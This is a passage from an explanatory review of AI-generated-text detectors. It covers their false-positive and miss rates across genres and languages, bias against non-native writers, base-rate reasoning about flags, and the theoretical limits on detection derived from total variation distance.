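Originality.AI wrongly flagged 19 human passages, and 16 of them were fiction, where it flagged 10% of the human passages. In a test on blogs or papers alone, its false-positive rate would have been about 1%.

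The miss rate also depended on which model wrote the text. In scientific writing, Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's imitations but 12% of Claude's. Each figure is based on just 33 passages, so the exact percentages could easily change if the test were repeated.

Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict on an AI passage as a miss, because none of its passages were mixed. If these verdicts counted as detections, Pangram's miss rate on imitations would fall from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. The false-positive rates would not change, because neither detector labeled any human passage mixed.

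### What zero errors can show

A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages can still have a false-positive rate above zero. Suppose the true rate is p and the passages are independent. The chance of seeing no errors is then

(1 − p)⁴⁹⁵

The chance of seeing no wrong flags falls to 5% when the true rate of wrong flags is about 0.6%, so the test cannot confidently rule out rates up to that level. Dividing 3 by the number of texts gives nearly the same answer. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 human essays would wrongly flag about 60.

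The passages were not fully independent, either. Each author supplied five, sometimes from the same work, and a detector that misclassifies one passage by an author is more likely to misclassify the others. In the extreme case, where a detector always classifies all five the same way, the test has only 99 independent results and the limit rises to 3%. The correct limit is probably between that and the figure for fully independent passages.

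The authors were also well known, and their work had been online for years. Companies train their detectors on old web text, so a detector may already have seen some of the passages, labelled as human. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) point out in *SnapJudge* that this risk affects all trained detectors. Only text from before 2022 is certain to be human, so detector makers and testers both use it.

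Testing a detector on texts from a collection it was trained on can inflate its detection rate. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested an open model from Pangram, which is separate from the company's commercial detector. The model detected 89.9% of AI-generated English texts when they included texts from a collection it had trained on, and 72.5% when they left those texts out.

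### Larger samples of human text

Small tests of the leading detectors usually find no false positives. For example, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human and 200 AI texts. By the same calculation as before, zero errors on 200 human texts is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 1.5%.

Much larger samples now exist for Pangram. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, chosen at random from a web archive, and it flagged two. Even allowing for chance, that suggests a false positive rate below about 0.03% for such pages. Desai and colleagues found no false positives for Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 human-written documents, which gives about the same limit. In their study, it also caught 96.7% of the documents written entirely by AI.

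These rates may not apply to kinds of text outside the samples. Visokay and colleagues found only two flagged web pages, counting both "AI" and "mixed" verdicts as flags. Isley and colleagues counted the same verdicts on application essays from before ChatGPT and found that Pangram 3.1 flagged between 1.4% and 2.8% of them, at least a hundred times the rate on web pages. Pangram 4 may be better than 3.1, but application essays are also more polished and conventional than most web pages. Nobody has published a test of both versions on both kinds of text.

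A detector's false positive rate can rise sharply when its threshold is used on a different kind of text. Visokay and colleagues set Pangram's open model to flag 1% of human English texts in a standard test collection. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the model was reacting more to page templates, such as menus and standard notices, than to anyone's prose. In the sample that Visokay and colleagues shared, Pangram 4 flagged none of the pages that the open model had wrongly flagged.

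Miss rates also vary with the test collection. Figures from Visokay and colleagues imply that Pangram 4 missed about 13% of the AI texts in RAID, a large English benchmark with AI text mostly from 2023-era models. That is roughly four times the rate Desai and colleagues found for version 4.1 on their documents. The difference may be partly due to the newer version, but a detector whose makers keep updating it for new models can also be weaker on old ones.

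### Scientific papers and mathematics

Epoch AI found that scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three detectors when AI imitated an author. Huang and colleagues studied an even harder case, passages from mathematical papers. They took human-written proofs and prose paragraphs from papers submitted to the arXiv research archive between 2019 and 2021. For each passage, they gave a model the rest of the paper and had it write the missing part in the paper's style. They used 15 models but tested Pangram only on text from the five strongest.

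Mathematicians write their papers in LaTeX, a markup language that records how each formula should look, but readers usually have only the PDF. Software that extracts text from a PDF can scramble formulas, for instance by turning an exponent into an ordinary digit. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* notes that Pangram 4.1's documentation warns about problems with PDF extraction.

| Detector and input | AI proofs detected | AI prose detected |
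|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2, LaTeX source | 13% | 58% |
| Pangram 4, LaTeX source | 36% | 80% |
| Pangram 4, text extracted from the PDF | 32% | 69% |
| Pangram 4, extracted text, new threshold | 66% | 87% |
| SnapJudge, image of the page | 92% | 93% |

The first three rows use Pangram's own verdicts. For the fourth, Huang and colleagues lowered Pangram's threshold until it flagged 0.1% of their human passages. This doubled the detection rate on proofs, so about half of the shortfall occurred because Pangram's original threshold was very high. But they set the new threshold using only 3,000 human passages, so it depends on the three or so that scored highest.

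SnapJudge is Huang and colleagues' own detector. It works from a picture of the page, which preserves the layout of the formulas. The rates in the table are for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. SnapJudge had an advantage over Pangram because Huang and colleagues trained it on tens of thousands of passages of exactly this kind, produced by the same 15 models. When they trained a smaller version with one model left out at a time, its detection rate on proofs fell from 88% to 81%. That is still well above Pangram's rate, so AI-written mathematics carries detectable traces. Like other detectors, SnapJudge flags some human text that AI has only polished.

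Pangram's own technical report gives a detection rate above 99% at a false-positive rate of 0.004%. The company excluded mathematical prompts from its evaluation, so the results on proofs do not contradict these figures. But a journal editor who read only the 99% figure would badly overestimate how many AI-written proofs the detector would catch.

Both studies tested Pangram 3.3.2, so its miss rates on scientific prose can be compared. It missed none of Epoch AI's 99 passages written from a plain request, 25% of the imitations, and 42% of the prose that models wrote to fit into an existing paper. The models and the sources of the text differed, so the prompt may not explain all of the increase. Still, text seems to be much harder to detect when the model has a person's writing to follow than when it has only a topic. Many users supply such writing because they ask for help with a document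 they have already started.

### Does the bias against non-native writers persist?

Since the study by Liang and colleagues, the best-known criticism of detectors has been that they discriminate against people who write in a second language. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, responded by running its own test. It reported a significant difference in false positives between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). A vendor's test of its own product deserves some suspicion, but independent work on current commercial detectors has not found a large gap either.

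The best independent evidence comes from Isley and colleagues, who tested detectors on admissions essays of 250 to 500 words written before ChatGPT. On the strictest count, GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1 each wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the applicants on average. The researchers found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test such as the TOEFL. There were so few errors that they could have missed a small difference, but they are unlikely to have missed one as large as Liang and colleagues found. The applicants were also competing for places on an American master's programme, so most probably wrote better English than the average TOEFL candidate.

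Schnell cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and found no sign that the detectors disadvantaged non-native writers. According to Schnell, the results differ from those of Liang and colleagues because Jiang's group trained and tested its detectors on the same kind of essay, while the seven 2023 detectors that Liang's group tested were general-purpose tools.

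A study of letters to a dermatology journal compared letters by authors from three Asian countries with letters by authors in the United States. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, note that the detectors classed 97% to 100% of the original letters as human. After AI had polished the letters, detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them whatever the authors' language background, according to Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*. Du and Koga object that an American affiliation is a poor sign of native English, since many researchers in the United States grew up elsewhere. Having non-native speakers in the American group would tend to hide a gap between the groups, but it cannot explain why detectors flagged so few of the original letters in either group.

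Non-native writers may still be flagged more often in practice if they use AI to correct their English more than native writers do, because detectors flag a good deal of AI-edited text. A false-positive rate measured on unaided writing would not reflect this.

Open detectors do much worse. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on 135,389 documents from a company that edits academic English. Most of the documents were research papers and application essays by non-native writers. Each came in two versions, the author's original and a revision by a native-speaking editor, and the study tested both. The table shows some of the results for 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence.

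| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The highest false-positive rates reflect the threshold more than the writers. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, whether or not 0.5 was a sensible cut-off for that detector. If a detector flags every document at a given threshold, nobody should use that threshold. The low rates are also hard to interpret because the study included no AI-written texts. Binoculars may have avoided false positives on these papers only because it rarely flags anything, including AI-written text.

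Comparing the two versions is more informative because the author and the content stay the same. Professional editing more than halved the false-positive rate for MAGE, a trained classifier, but raised it for Fast-DetectGPT, which uses word probabilities. More heavily edited documents tended to show larger changes in the same directions. If detectors penalised non-native English as such, editing should have lowered the rate for every detector. A plausible reason for the increase is that editors replace unusual phrasing with standard phrasing, which makes a text more predictable. A non-native writer's mistakes may therefore make false positives less likely with a detector like Fast-DetectGPT.

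The study has no group of native writers, so it cannot directly measure a gap between native and non-native writers. It also leaves out commercial detectors, and one of the three researchers works for the editing company. But it shows that "bias against non-native writers" is too simple a description, because the same change in someone's English can help with one detector and hurt with another.

There is less evidence for other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing styles for AI, but measuring the false-positive rate for autistic writers would require a large sample of their work from before 2022.

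### Languages other than English

Detectors miss far more AI text in languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues tested several on a multilingual collection of essays, news, scientific papers and social media posts, with AI text from 2023-era models. Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the AI texts, Pangram's open model 36.3% and Binoculars 15.1%. An open classifier based on RoBERTa caught only 0.5% of the non-English AI texts. On English texts from RAID, Binoculars caught 72.7% of the AI texts. Its threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate in both tests.

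Pangram 4's result shows that most of these texts contain traces of AI that the weaker detectors missed. The open detectors probably had too little training text in the relevant languages, and Binoculars depends on language models that may be poor at predicting text in those languages.

False positives in other languages are harder to assess. Pangram 4 wrongly flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from a sample that covers all languages, which is encouraging for that detector. Originality.AI failed to recognise 8 of 100 unedited human articles as human in the Arabic study by Almohaimeed and colleagues. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that the conditions in which people produce a text can confound detection in Russian.

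An average over many languages can also hide large differences between them. The multilingual collection includes Chinese, German, Russian and Italian, but not French, Spanish, Dutch or Japanese. In the web sample, 55.5% of the non-English pages were in languages for which Visokay and colleagues had no labelled test texts. They therefore had to use the same threshold and pooled detection rate for all non-English languages.

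## What a flag shows about a particular text

Error rates measure how often a detector mislabels texts in large collections whose origin is known. Someone judging a single flagged essay instead needs to know how likely it is that AI wrote it.

A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% flags 1% of the human-written texts it checks. This doesn't mean that a flagged text is 99% certain to be AI-written, because that probability also depends on the base rate, which is the share of checked texts that are AI-written. If most of the texts are human-written, even a low false-positive rate can mean that a large share of the flags are wrong.

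### From error rates to false flags

Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Among all the texts checked, a share b × d are AI texts with a flag, and a share (1 − b) × f are human texts with a flag. So

share of flags that are false = (1 − b) × f / [(1 − b) × f + b × d]

The table applies this to 10,000 texts and a detector that catches 90% of AI text.

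| Base rate | False-positive rate | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 90 of 990 (9%) |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 99 of 189 (52%) |
| 1% | 0.01% | 90 | about 1 | about 1 of 91 (1%) |

The first two rows use the same detector, but its flags go from mostly right to mostly wrong because AI text is rarer in the second. Schnell gives a similar example of a detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI essays and 95% of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-generated, 95% of its flags are correct, which matches the intuitive reading. If 1% are AI-generated, only 16% of its flags are correct.

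The same calculation is simpler in odds:

odds of AI after a flag = odds of AI before it × d / f

For a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, d / f is 90, so a flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-generated by 90, whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9 before the flag and 10 to 1 after it.

Users rarely know the base rate, but they can estimate it from the share of texts that the detector flags:

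base rate = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

In the first row of the table, the detector flags 9.9% of the texts, so the estimated base rate is (9.9 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 10%. Visokay and colleagues used a much fuller version of this correction to estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. When AI text is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can change the estimate a lot. In the second row, the detector flags 1.89% of the texts. If its false-positive rate were 1.5% instead of 1%, the estimated base rate would drop from 1% to 0.4%.

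The master's applications that Isley and colleagues studied show that the same flag can be much more reliable in one year than in another. GPTZero flagged 0.3% of the 2022 essays as AI with high confidence, and nearly all of those flags must have been wrong, since ChatGPT had only just come out. In 2025 it flagged 29.4% of essays with the same confidence. If it still wrongly flags no more than 0.3% of human essays, at most about one in 100 of the 2025 flags is false.

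It is less clear which group's base rate to use for a particular person. In 2025, 69% of international applicants had at least one flagged essay, against 39% of domestic applicants. If each group had its own base rate, the same flag would be stronger evidence against an international applicant because of what other international applicants did. Sometimes there is no obvious group. Visokay and colleagues mention that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Anyone weighing that flag has to guess how common AI writing is among prize-winning stories. The guess matters less if the detector has a very low false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.01%, about 1% of flags are false if one story in 100 is AI-generated, and about 0.1% are false if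 one in ten is.

### Checking the same writer many times

A student may submit 40 essays during a degree. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays and its errors are independent, an honest student has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of getting at least one flag, a 6% chance of getting two or more, and less than a 1% chance of getting three or more. On these assumptions, three flags in a long record are strong evidence of AI use, but one means little.

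That conclusion about three flags fails if the detector tends to repeat its errors on the same writer. In the extreme case, it flags everything written by 1% of honest writers and nothing written by the other 99%. The false-positive rate per essay is still 1%, but each writer in that 1% gets 40 flags, and the later ones add no evidence beyond the first.

Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. They respond to style, as Park and colleagues found when professional editing shifted detectors' scores, and people tend to keep their style from one essay to the next. The admissions data show signs of this. For every 100 applicants in 2022, Pangram returned about 14 "AI" or "mixed" verdicts, which fell on about 12 people. About two of those verdicts were therefore repeats, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Once an honest writer had been flagged, a second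 flag was more likely than the first had been, so a committee that multiplies the probabilities will overstate the evidence against the writer.

### When two detectors agree

A second detector adds evidence only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts and their mistakes are independent, both will flag only one human text in 10,000. If they always make mistakes on the same texts, the second flag adds no evidence.

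The seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested in 2023 shared many of their mistakes. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 of 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, at most about three essays would have received all seven flags. Most of the detectors relied on the same older language model, so seven flags on one essay were much weaker evidence than they seemed.

Visokay and colleagues found nearly the opposite in October 2026 with two detectors of different kinds, Binoculars and Pangram's open model, which is a trained classifier. They ran both on 1.77 million web pages from before 2022 that were wholly or partly in English. Binoculars flagged about 3% of the pages and the open model about 10%. Both flagged the same 5,278 pages (0.3%), compared with 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their flags was −0.002.

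The two detectors' results on AI text were correlated, at between 0.18 and 0.48 depending on the collection. Some AI texts are easier than others for both detectors to catch. In the RAID benchmark, each detector caught about 72% of the AI texts, and 58% were caught by both, compared with the 52% expected if the results were independent. This correlation makes two flags slightly stronger evidence that a text is AI-written. It also makes two clean results weaker evidence that a text is human-written, because 13% of the AI texts got past both detectors instead of the expected 8%.

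So agreement between two detectors of different kinds is considerably stronger evidence than one flag, at least for an average web page. How much stronger is harder to say for one person's essay, because a correlation near zero across all pages can hide a positive one among similar pages. On English-only pages, Binoculars made most of its errors on short pages and the open model made most on long ones. Based on the published rates, this difference alone would reduce the number of joint flags by about a sixth, enough to hide some shared errors among pages of the same length. Visokay and colleagues do not report the correlation within length groups for human pages. An average over websites also doesn't rule out a writer whose formulaic prose sets off both detectors every time.

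Two detectors from the same company are a weaker check on each other than two from different developers. On AI text from RAID, Pangram 4's results correlated at 0.43 with those of Pangram's open model and at 0.24 with those of Binoculars. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their estimates because including it would have meant counting much of the same evidence twice.

The risk of a false positive also rises if the user keeps trying detectors until one flags the text, instead of choosing one in advance. A teacher who tries up to five independent detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, has a 4.9% chance of getting a flag on a human-written essay.

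*FIBER* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) combines detectors formally. It starts from the share of AI texts in past data and updates it with a Fast-DetectGPT score and the yes-or-no verdicts of several other detectors. The model allows for some texts being hard for many detectors at once, so it does not treat every agreeing verdict as independent evidence. On a benchmark of 32,000 texts, the combination raised the AUROC from 0.600, for Fast-DetectGPT alone, to 0.664, which is still poor. On data unlike its training data, it scored 0.889, below the 0.922 of Fast-DetectGPT alone. The benchmark is balanced between human and AI texts, so its starting share would be far too high for a class in which few students use AI.

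### What the percentage on the screen means

The leading commercial detectors all display percentages, but these measure different things:

- Turnitin's figure is the share of the qualifying text (ordinary prose in paragraphs) that it judges likely to be AI-generated, according to Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the Similarity Report*.
- Pangram's figure is the share of the document that it judges AI-generated or AI-assisted, and Pangram arrives at it by scoring the text in segments.
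- GPTZero's figure is the model's confidence in its label for the whole text. GPTZero explains that "100% AI" does not mean that AI wrote every sentence.

A score of 50% from Pangram means that it classified about half of the document as AI-written, possibly with high confidence. The same score from GPTZero means that its classification of the whole document is uncertain.

GPTZero's figure comes closest to a probability of AI authorship, but it still has a base rate built into it. Schnell points out that a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts may not give correct probabilities in a classroom with a different mix. Suppose a score of 98% is exactly right for the balanced collection. The odds of AI authorship are then 49 to 1, and because the starting odds were even, the evidence from the text multiplies them by 49. In a class where 10% of essays are AI-generated, the same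 text has an 84% chance of being AI-generated. If only 1% are, the chance is 33%.

Percentages are also too coarse at the top of the scale. Huang and colleagues set very strict thresholds for SnapJudge, their detector for mathematical papers, and found that the computed probabilities near those thresholds were no longer distinguishable, so they had to use the network's raw scores instead. Two texts that both show "100%" can differ a great deal in how strongly they resemble AI text.

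Turnitin shows an asterisk instead of any score from 1% to 19% because its tests found more false positives in that range. In *How should I review the AI Writing report?*, the company also tells teachers to treat the score as a single data point.

### Short texts and declining to answer

Turnitin does not score texts shorter than 300 words. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that the minimum was originally 150 words, and that the company doubled it within weeks of the detector's launch because accuracy improved with length.

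Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what happens when a detector does score short texts with a threshold set on long ones. Many detectors average a score over all the tokens in a text, and an average over fewer tokens varies more. If the typical human score stays the same at every length, more human texts stray over the threshold as they get shorter:

false-positive rate at length n = 1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

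Here n₀ is the length at which the makers set the threshold, Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, and z is 2.33 for a 1% false-positive rate. The rate rises from 1% to 5% at half that length and to 12% at a quarter of it.

They tested this on Wikipedia articles, news and product reviews, with AI text from two small open models. When its threshold was set to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens, Binoculars flagged 29% of human texts at 10 tokens. A detector that uses log-likelihood, the average log-probability of the words, flagged only 1%. Its typical score for human texts falls sharply when they are short, presumably because a language model predicts every word less well with little context. This makes short texts look less like AI, whether a human or an AI wrote them.

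Setting a separate threshold for each text length brought the average false-positive rate back to 5% at every length, but short texts still contained little evidence of who wrote them. At 10 tokens, Binoculars caught 10.5% of AI texts, so a flag only about doubled the odds that a text was AI-written. If 10% of the texts checked were AI-written, roughly four in five of those flags would be false. Log-likelihood caught 3.7% of AI texts, less than the share of human texts it flagged. At 200 tokens, Binoculars caught 59%, and a flag multiplied the odds by about 12.

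Janga and Zhan therefore let the detector withhold a verdict. They estimate the detection rate on known AI texts of each length, and if the upper end of the margin of error is below a chosen minimum, the detector reports insufficient evidence. This decision depends only on a text's length, not its score, so it does not change the false-positive rate among texts that get a verdict. With a minimum of 80%, none of the three detectors they tested gave a verdict at any length up to 200 tokens. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars did, and only at 200 tokens. They estimate that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to detect 80% of AI texts.

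The study includes no commercial detectors, and two of these, Pangram and GPTZero, did much better on short text in Jabarian and Imas's 2025 tests. A correct average can also hide large differences between kinds of text. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood threshold that was correct for the three sources combined flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages.

A minimum detection rate is an odd test of whether to trust a flag. A detector that caught only 30% of short AI texts but wrongly flagged one human text in 10,000 would fail an 80% minimum, yet each of its flags would multiply the odds that the text is AI-written by 3,000. The minimum mainly protects people from relying on a "human" verdict from a detector that misses most AI text. To protect writers from false accusations, a detector should decline to give a verdict when the ratio of its detection rate to its false-positive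 rate is too low for texts of that length and kind.

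## Mathematical limits on telling human from machine text

A detector may miss AI text because it is a poor detector or because the text contains too little evidence for any detector to identify it. Since 2023, researchers have used probability theory to study how accurate the best possible detector could be. People often cite their results as proof that AI detection cannot work. The mathematics is mostly standard, and the main dispute is whether its assumptions hold for actual writing.

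### Total variation distance

The proofs assume that people produce each possible text with one probability and an AI model produces it with another. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much these two probability distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. It equals half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities.

Suppose that only three texts are possible:

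| Text | Probability from a person | Probability from the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The differences add up to 0.8, so TV is 0.4. A detector based on this table could flag only text C, which would catch 60% of AI texts and wrongly flag 20% of human ones. If it flagged B as well, the rates would be 90% and 50%. Either way, the detection rate is 40 percentage points above the false-positive rate, and no other choice gives a larger gap. In general, TV is the largest gap between these two rates that any detector can achieve.

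Schnell derives the lowest possible average error in the same way. If half of all texts are AI-generated, this error is (1 − TV)/2, or 30% in this example. It is zero only if TV is exactly 1, meaning the model could never produce a text that a person might write. Some texts could come from either, so perfect detection is impossible, but the unavoidable error could still be tiny.

### A ceiling for judging one text

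Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this gap into a limit on AUROC, the chance that a random AI text scores above a random human one. The argument has three steps:

1. The detection rate can be at most the false-positive rate plus TV, and it cannot exceed 100%.
2. On a graph of the detection rate against the false-positive rate, the detector's curve therefore cannot rise above a line that starts at height TV and climbs to 100%.
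3. The area under that line is the whole square, with area 1, minus a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV.

So

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At 0.9, it is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
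| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The limit therefore matters only if human and machine writing are statistically similar. At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.9, it allows an almost perfect AUROC. Detection with few false positives is more demanding. A detector can catch 90% of AI text while wrongly flagging 1% of human text only if TV is at least 0.89.

The theorem holds for any two distributions, so it doesn't show how close AI text is to human text. To conclude that detection will get harder, Sadasivan and colleagues also need to show that more advanced models have a smaller TV from human writing. They support this with two experiments. In one, they trained small neural networks on three-token sequences from an artificial language, for which they could calculate TV exactly. In the other, they compared text from four sizes of GPT-2 with web text. There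 are too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared the sequences of groups. TV fell in both experiments as the models got larger.

This is weak evidence about current chatbots. Sorting tokens into five groups discards most of what distinguishes one text from another, so the GPT-2 estimates could be far below the true TV. GPT-2 was also trained only to predict text, whereas developers train chatbots further to give answers people like. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model that helps people with moderate English may write better than they do, and that this difference makes its text detectable.

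*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) takes the premise furthest, describing convergence with human text as "the intended goal of LLM training" and detection as "a transient phenomenon" that works only until models get close enough. Detection would be transient if models were converging on human writing, but the theorem gives no reason to think they are.

### Many texts from one source

The ceiling applies to one observation. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a detector often has more than one, such as all the posts from a social media account, and that small differences add up.

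Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts, and the posts do not differ in any other way. The total variation distance (TV) for a single post is 0.2, and a detector that flags every post with the phrase will wrongly flag 40% of human posts. With 100 posts from the same account, the detector can count how many contain the phrase. The expected count is 40 for a human account and 60 for an AI account, with a standard deviation of about 5 for both. If the detector flags accounts with at least 52 such posts, it catches about 96% of AI accounts and wrongly flags about 1% of human ones.

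Chakraborty and colleagues calculate how many texts are enough for the best detector to reach a given AUROC. If δ is the TV for one text and ε is the desired AUROC, then

n = (1/δ²) × ln(2 / (1 − ε))

For an AUROC of 0.99, this gives about 130 texts at a TV of 0.2 and about 13,000 at a TV of 0.02. If the distributions are ten times closer, the detector needs 100 times as many texts, but some number is always enough unless the distributions are identical.

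The proof has a gap because it assumes that the best detector always reaches the AUROC ceiling. In the three-text example, the ceiling is 0.82 but the best detector reaches only 0.76. The best detector does always reach at least (1 + TV)/2. Using that value instead raises the number of texts required at a TV of 0.2 from about 130 to about 230, but the general conclusion still holds.

The formula also assumes that the texts are independent: once the source is known, one text gives no information about the next. Posts written on different days about different subjects may come fairly close to this, but sentences in the same essay do not, because a single choice of topic, tone or prompt affects all of them. A hundred sentences from one essay therefore provide less evidence than a hundred separate posts. Sadasivan and colleagues raise this objection and add that a teacher cannot reasonably ask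 a student to write several essays for one assignment.

A second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues allows for dependence between sentences. It divides the text into independent blocks, such as topics, and uses a number ρ, from 0 to 1, for how strongly each sentence in a block depends on the earlier ones. The theorem works well for an account with many separate posts, since each new block adds evidence. But if a whole essay is one block, the proof gives no guarantee at any length once ρ exceeds about half of δ, the TV per sentence. If δ is 0.2, for example, a ρ of just over 0.1 removes the guarantee.

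Longer texts help real detectors. In tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, the AUROC of OpenAI's older detectors and ZeroGPT rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the texts got longer. A simple classifier's AUROC also rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. If its scores followed a bell curve and it simply added the scores of the two texts, the AUROC should have risen only to about 0.81, so accumulating evidence probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

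The source also has to be consistent. If a person writes some of an account's posts and AI writes the rest, the account differs less from a human one. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the argument to AI text with a human-like share α, which reduces the effective total variation distance from δ to (1 − α)δ. When α is one half, a detector needs four times as many texts.

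More text can make a false accusation more likely for an unusual writer, as repeated checks can for one student. If somebody naturally uses a phrase typical of AI text in 60% of their posts, 100 posts will make the account seem almost certain to be an AI's, because the calculation assumes that all people use the phrase at the same rate.

### Many kinds of human writer

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) starts from the problem that a university doesn't know how each student normally writes. A detector therefore has to work for a range of distributions of human writing at once, some of which may be close to the AI's. This difficulty would remain even if AI models stopped improving.

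Garland derives two limits, both from the rule that a detection rate can exceed a false-positive rate by at most TV. Write β for the detection rate, and suppose that a share π of students write within a TV of δ from the AI. Each of those students must then face a false-positive rate of at least β − δ. Even if the detector never wrongly flags anybody else, the average over all students is

average false-positive rate ≥ π × (β − δ)

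In Garland's example, 10% of students write within 0.05 of the AI and the detector catches 80% of AI text. The average false-positive rate is then at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5%, or 750 false accusations if 10,000 students each submit one essay.

For the second limit, suppose that a university promises that no student will face a false-positive rate above α. The promise must also hold for the student whose writing is closest to the AI's. If that student's TV is δ*, then

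detection rate ≤ α + δ*

With a promise of 1% and a closest student at 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI text.

Both derivations are correct, and if their inputs are right, no improvement in detectors would change the results. But Garland says the inputs are illustrative and were chosen to reproduce the false-positive rates of 10% to 20% reported in earlier studies. Garland argues that they are also plausible, citing the high false-positive rates that Liang and colleagues found on TOEFL essays. Those rates show that the detectors of 2023 could not tell the essays from AI text, but a better detector might have done so. Garland makes the same point later in the paper, writing that a classifier's failure is evidence of a small total variation distance only if the classifier is close to the best possible one.

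Garland also cites estimates of 0.2 to 0.4 for the total variation distance (TV) between AI text and human writing as a whole. The TV for a group's pooled writing can never exceed the average TV of its members, so individual students' writing is, on average, at least as far from AI text as these estimates indicate.

A TV of 0.05 is a very strong assumption about one person. Somebody who knew both the student's writing habits and the AI's output perfectly would still be wrong 47.5% of the time when judging an essay equally likely to come from either. The second limit is also very sensitive to outliers. A single student whose writing was that close to the AI's would limit the detection rate to 6% for everybody, because the promise covers every student.

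### What low error rates imply about TV

TV is at least as large as any detector's detection rate minus its false-positive rate, so a good test result sets a minimum for TV. Pangram and GPTZero made no errors in *Synthetic Sources?*, where the AI models wrote from the first four words of a human text. Given the sample sizes, each detector's true error rates are probably no higher than about 1.5%, so TV for texts like these is probably at least 0.97. The same calculation gives about 0.98 for Pangram's results on the plainly prompted passages in Epoch AI's June 2026 test. At these values, the AUROC ceiling is above 0.999 and has no practical effect.

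The models in these tests are far more capable than GPT-2, yet their plainly prompted text can still be distinguished from human writing. Desai and colleagues found that the strongest general-purpose models matched trained detectors at judging whether a single document was AI-written, with false-positive rates near zero.

Low error rates also limit how many people can write like an AI. Rearranging Garland's first formula gives

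π ≤ average false-positive rate / (β − δ)

Isley and colleagues found that Pangram labeled at most 0.1% of admissions essays from before ChatGPT as AI-written. If it catches 80% of AI-written admissions essays, it would flag a student whose writing is within 0.05 of the AI's at least 75% of the time. At most 0.001/0.75 of the applicants, or about one in 750, can therefore write that much like the AI, whereas Garland's example assumes one in ten. Other groups of students may include more such writers, and the detector would still flag them often even if its average false positive rate is low.

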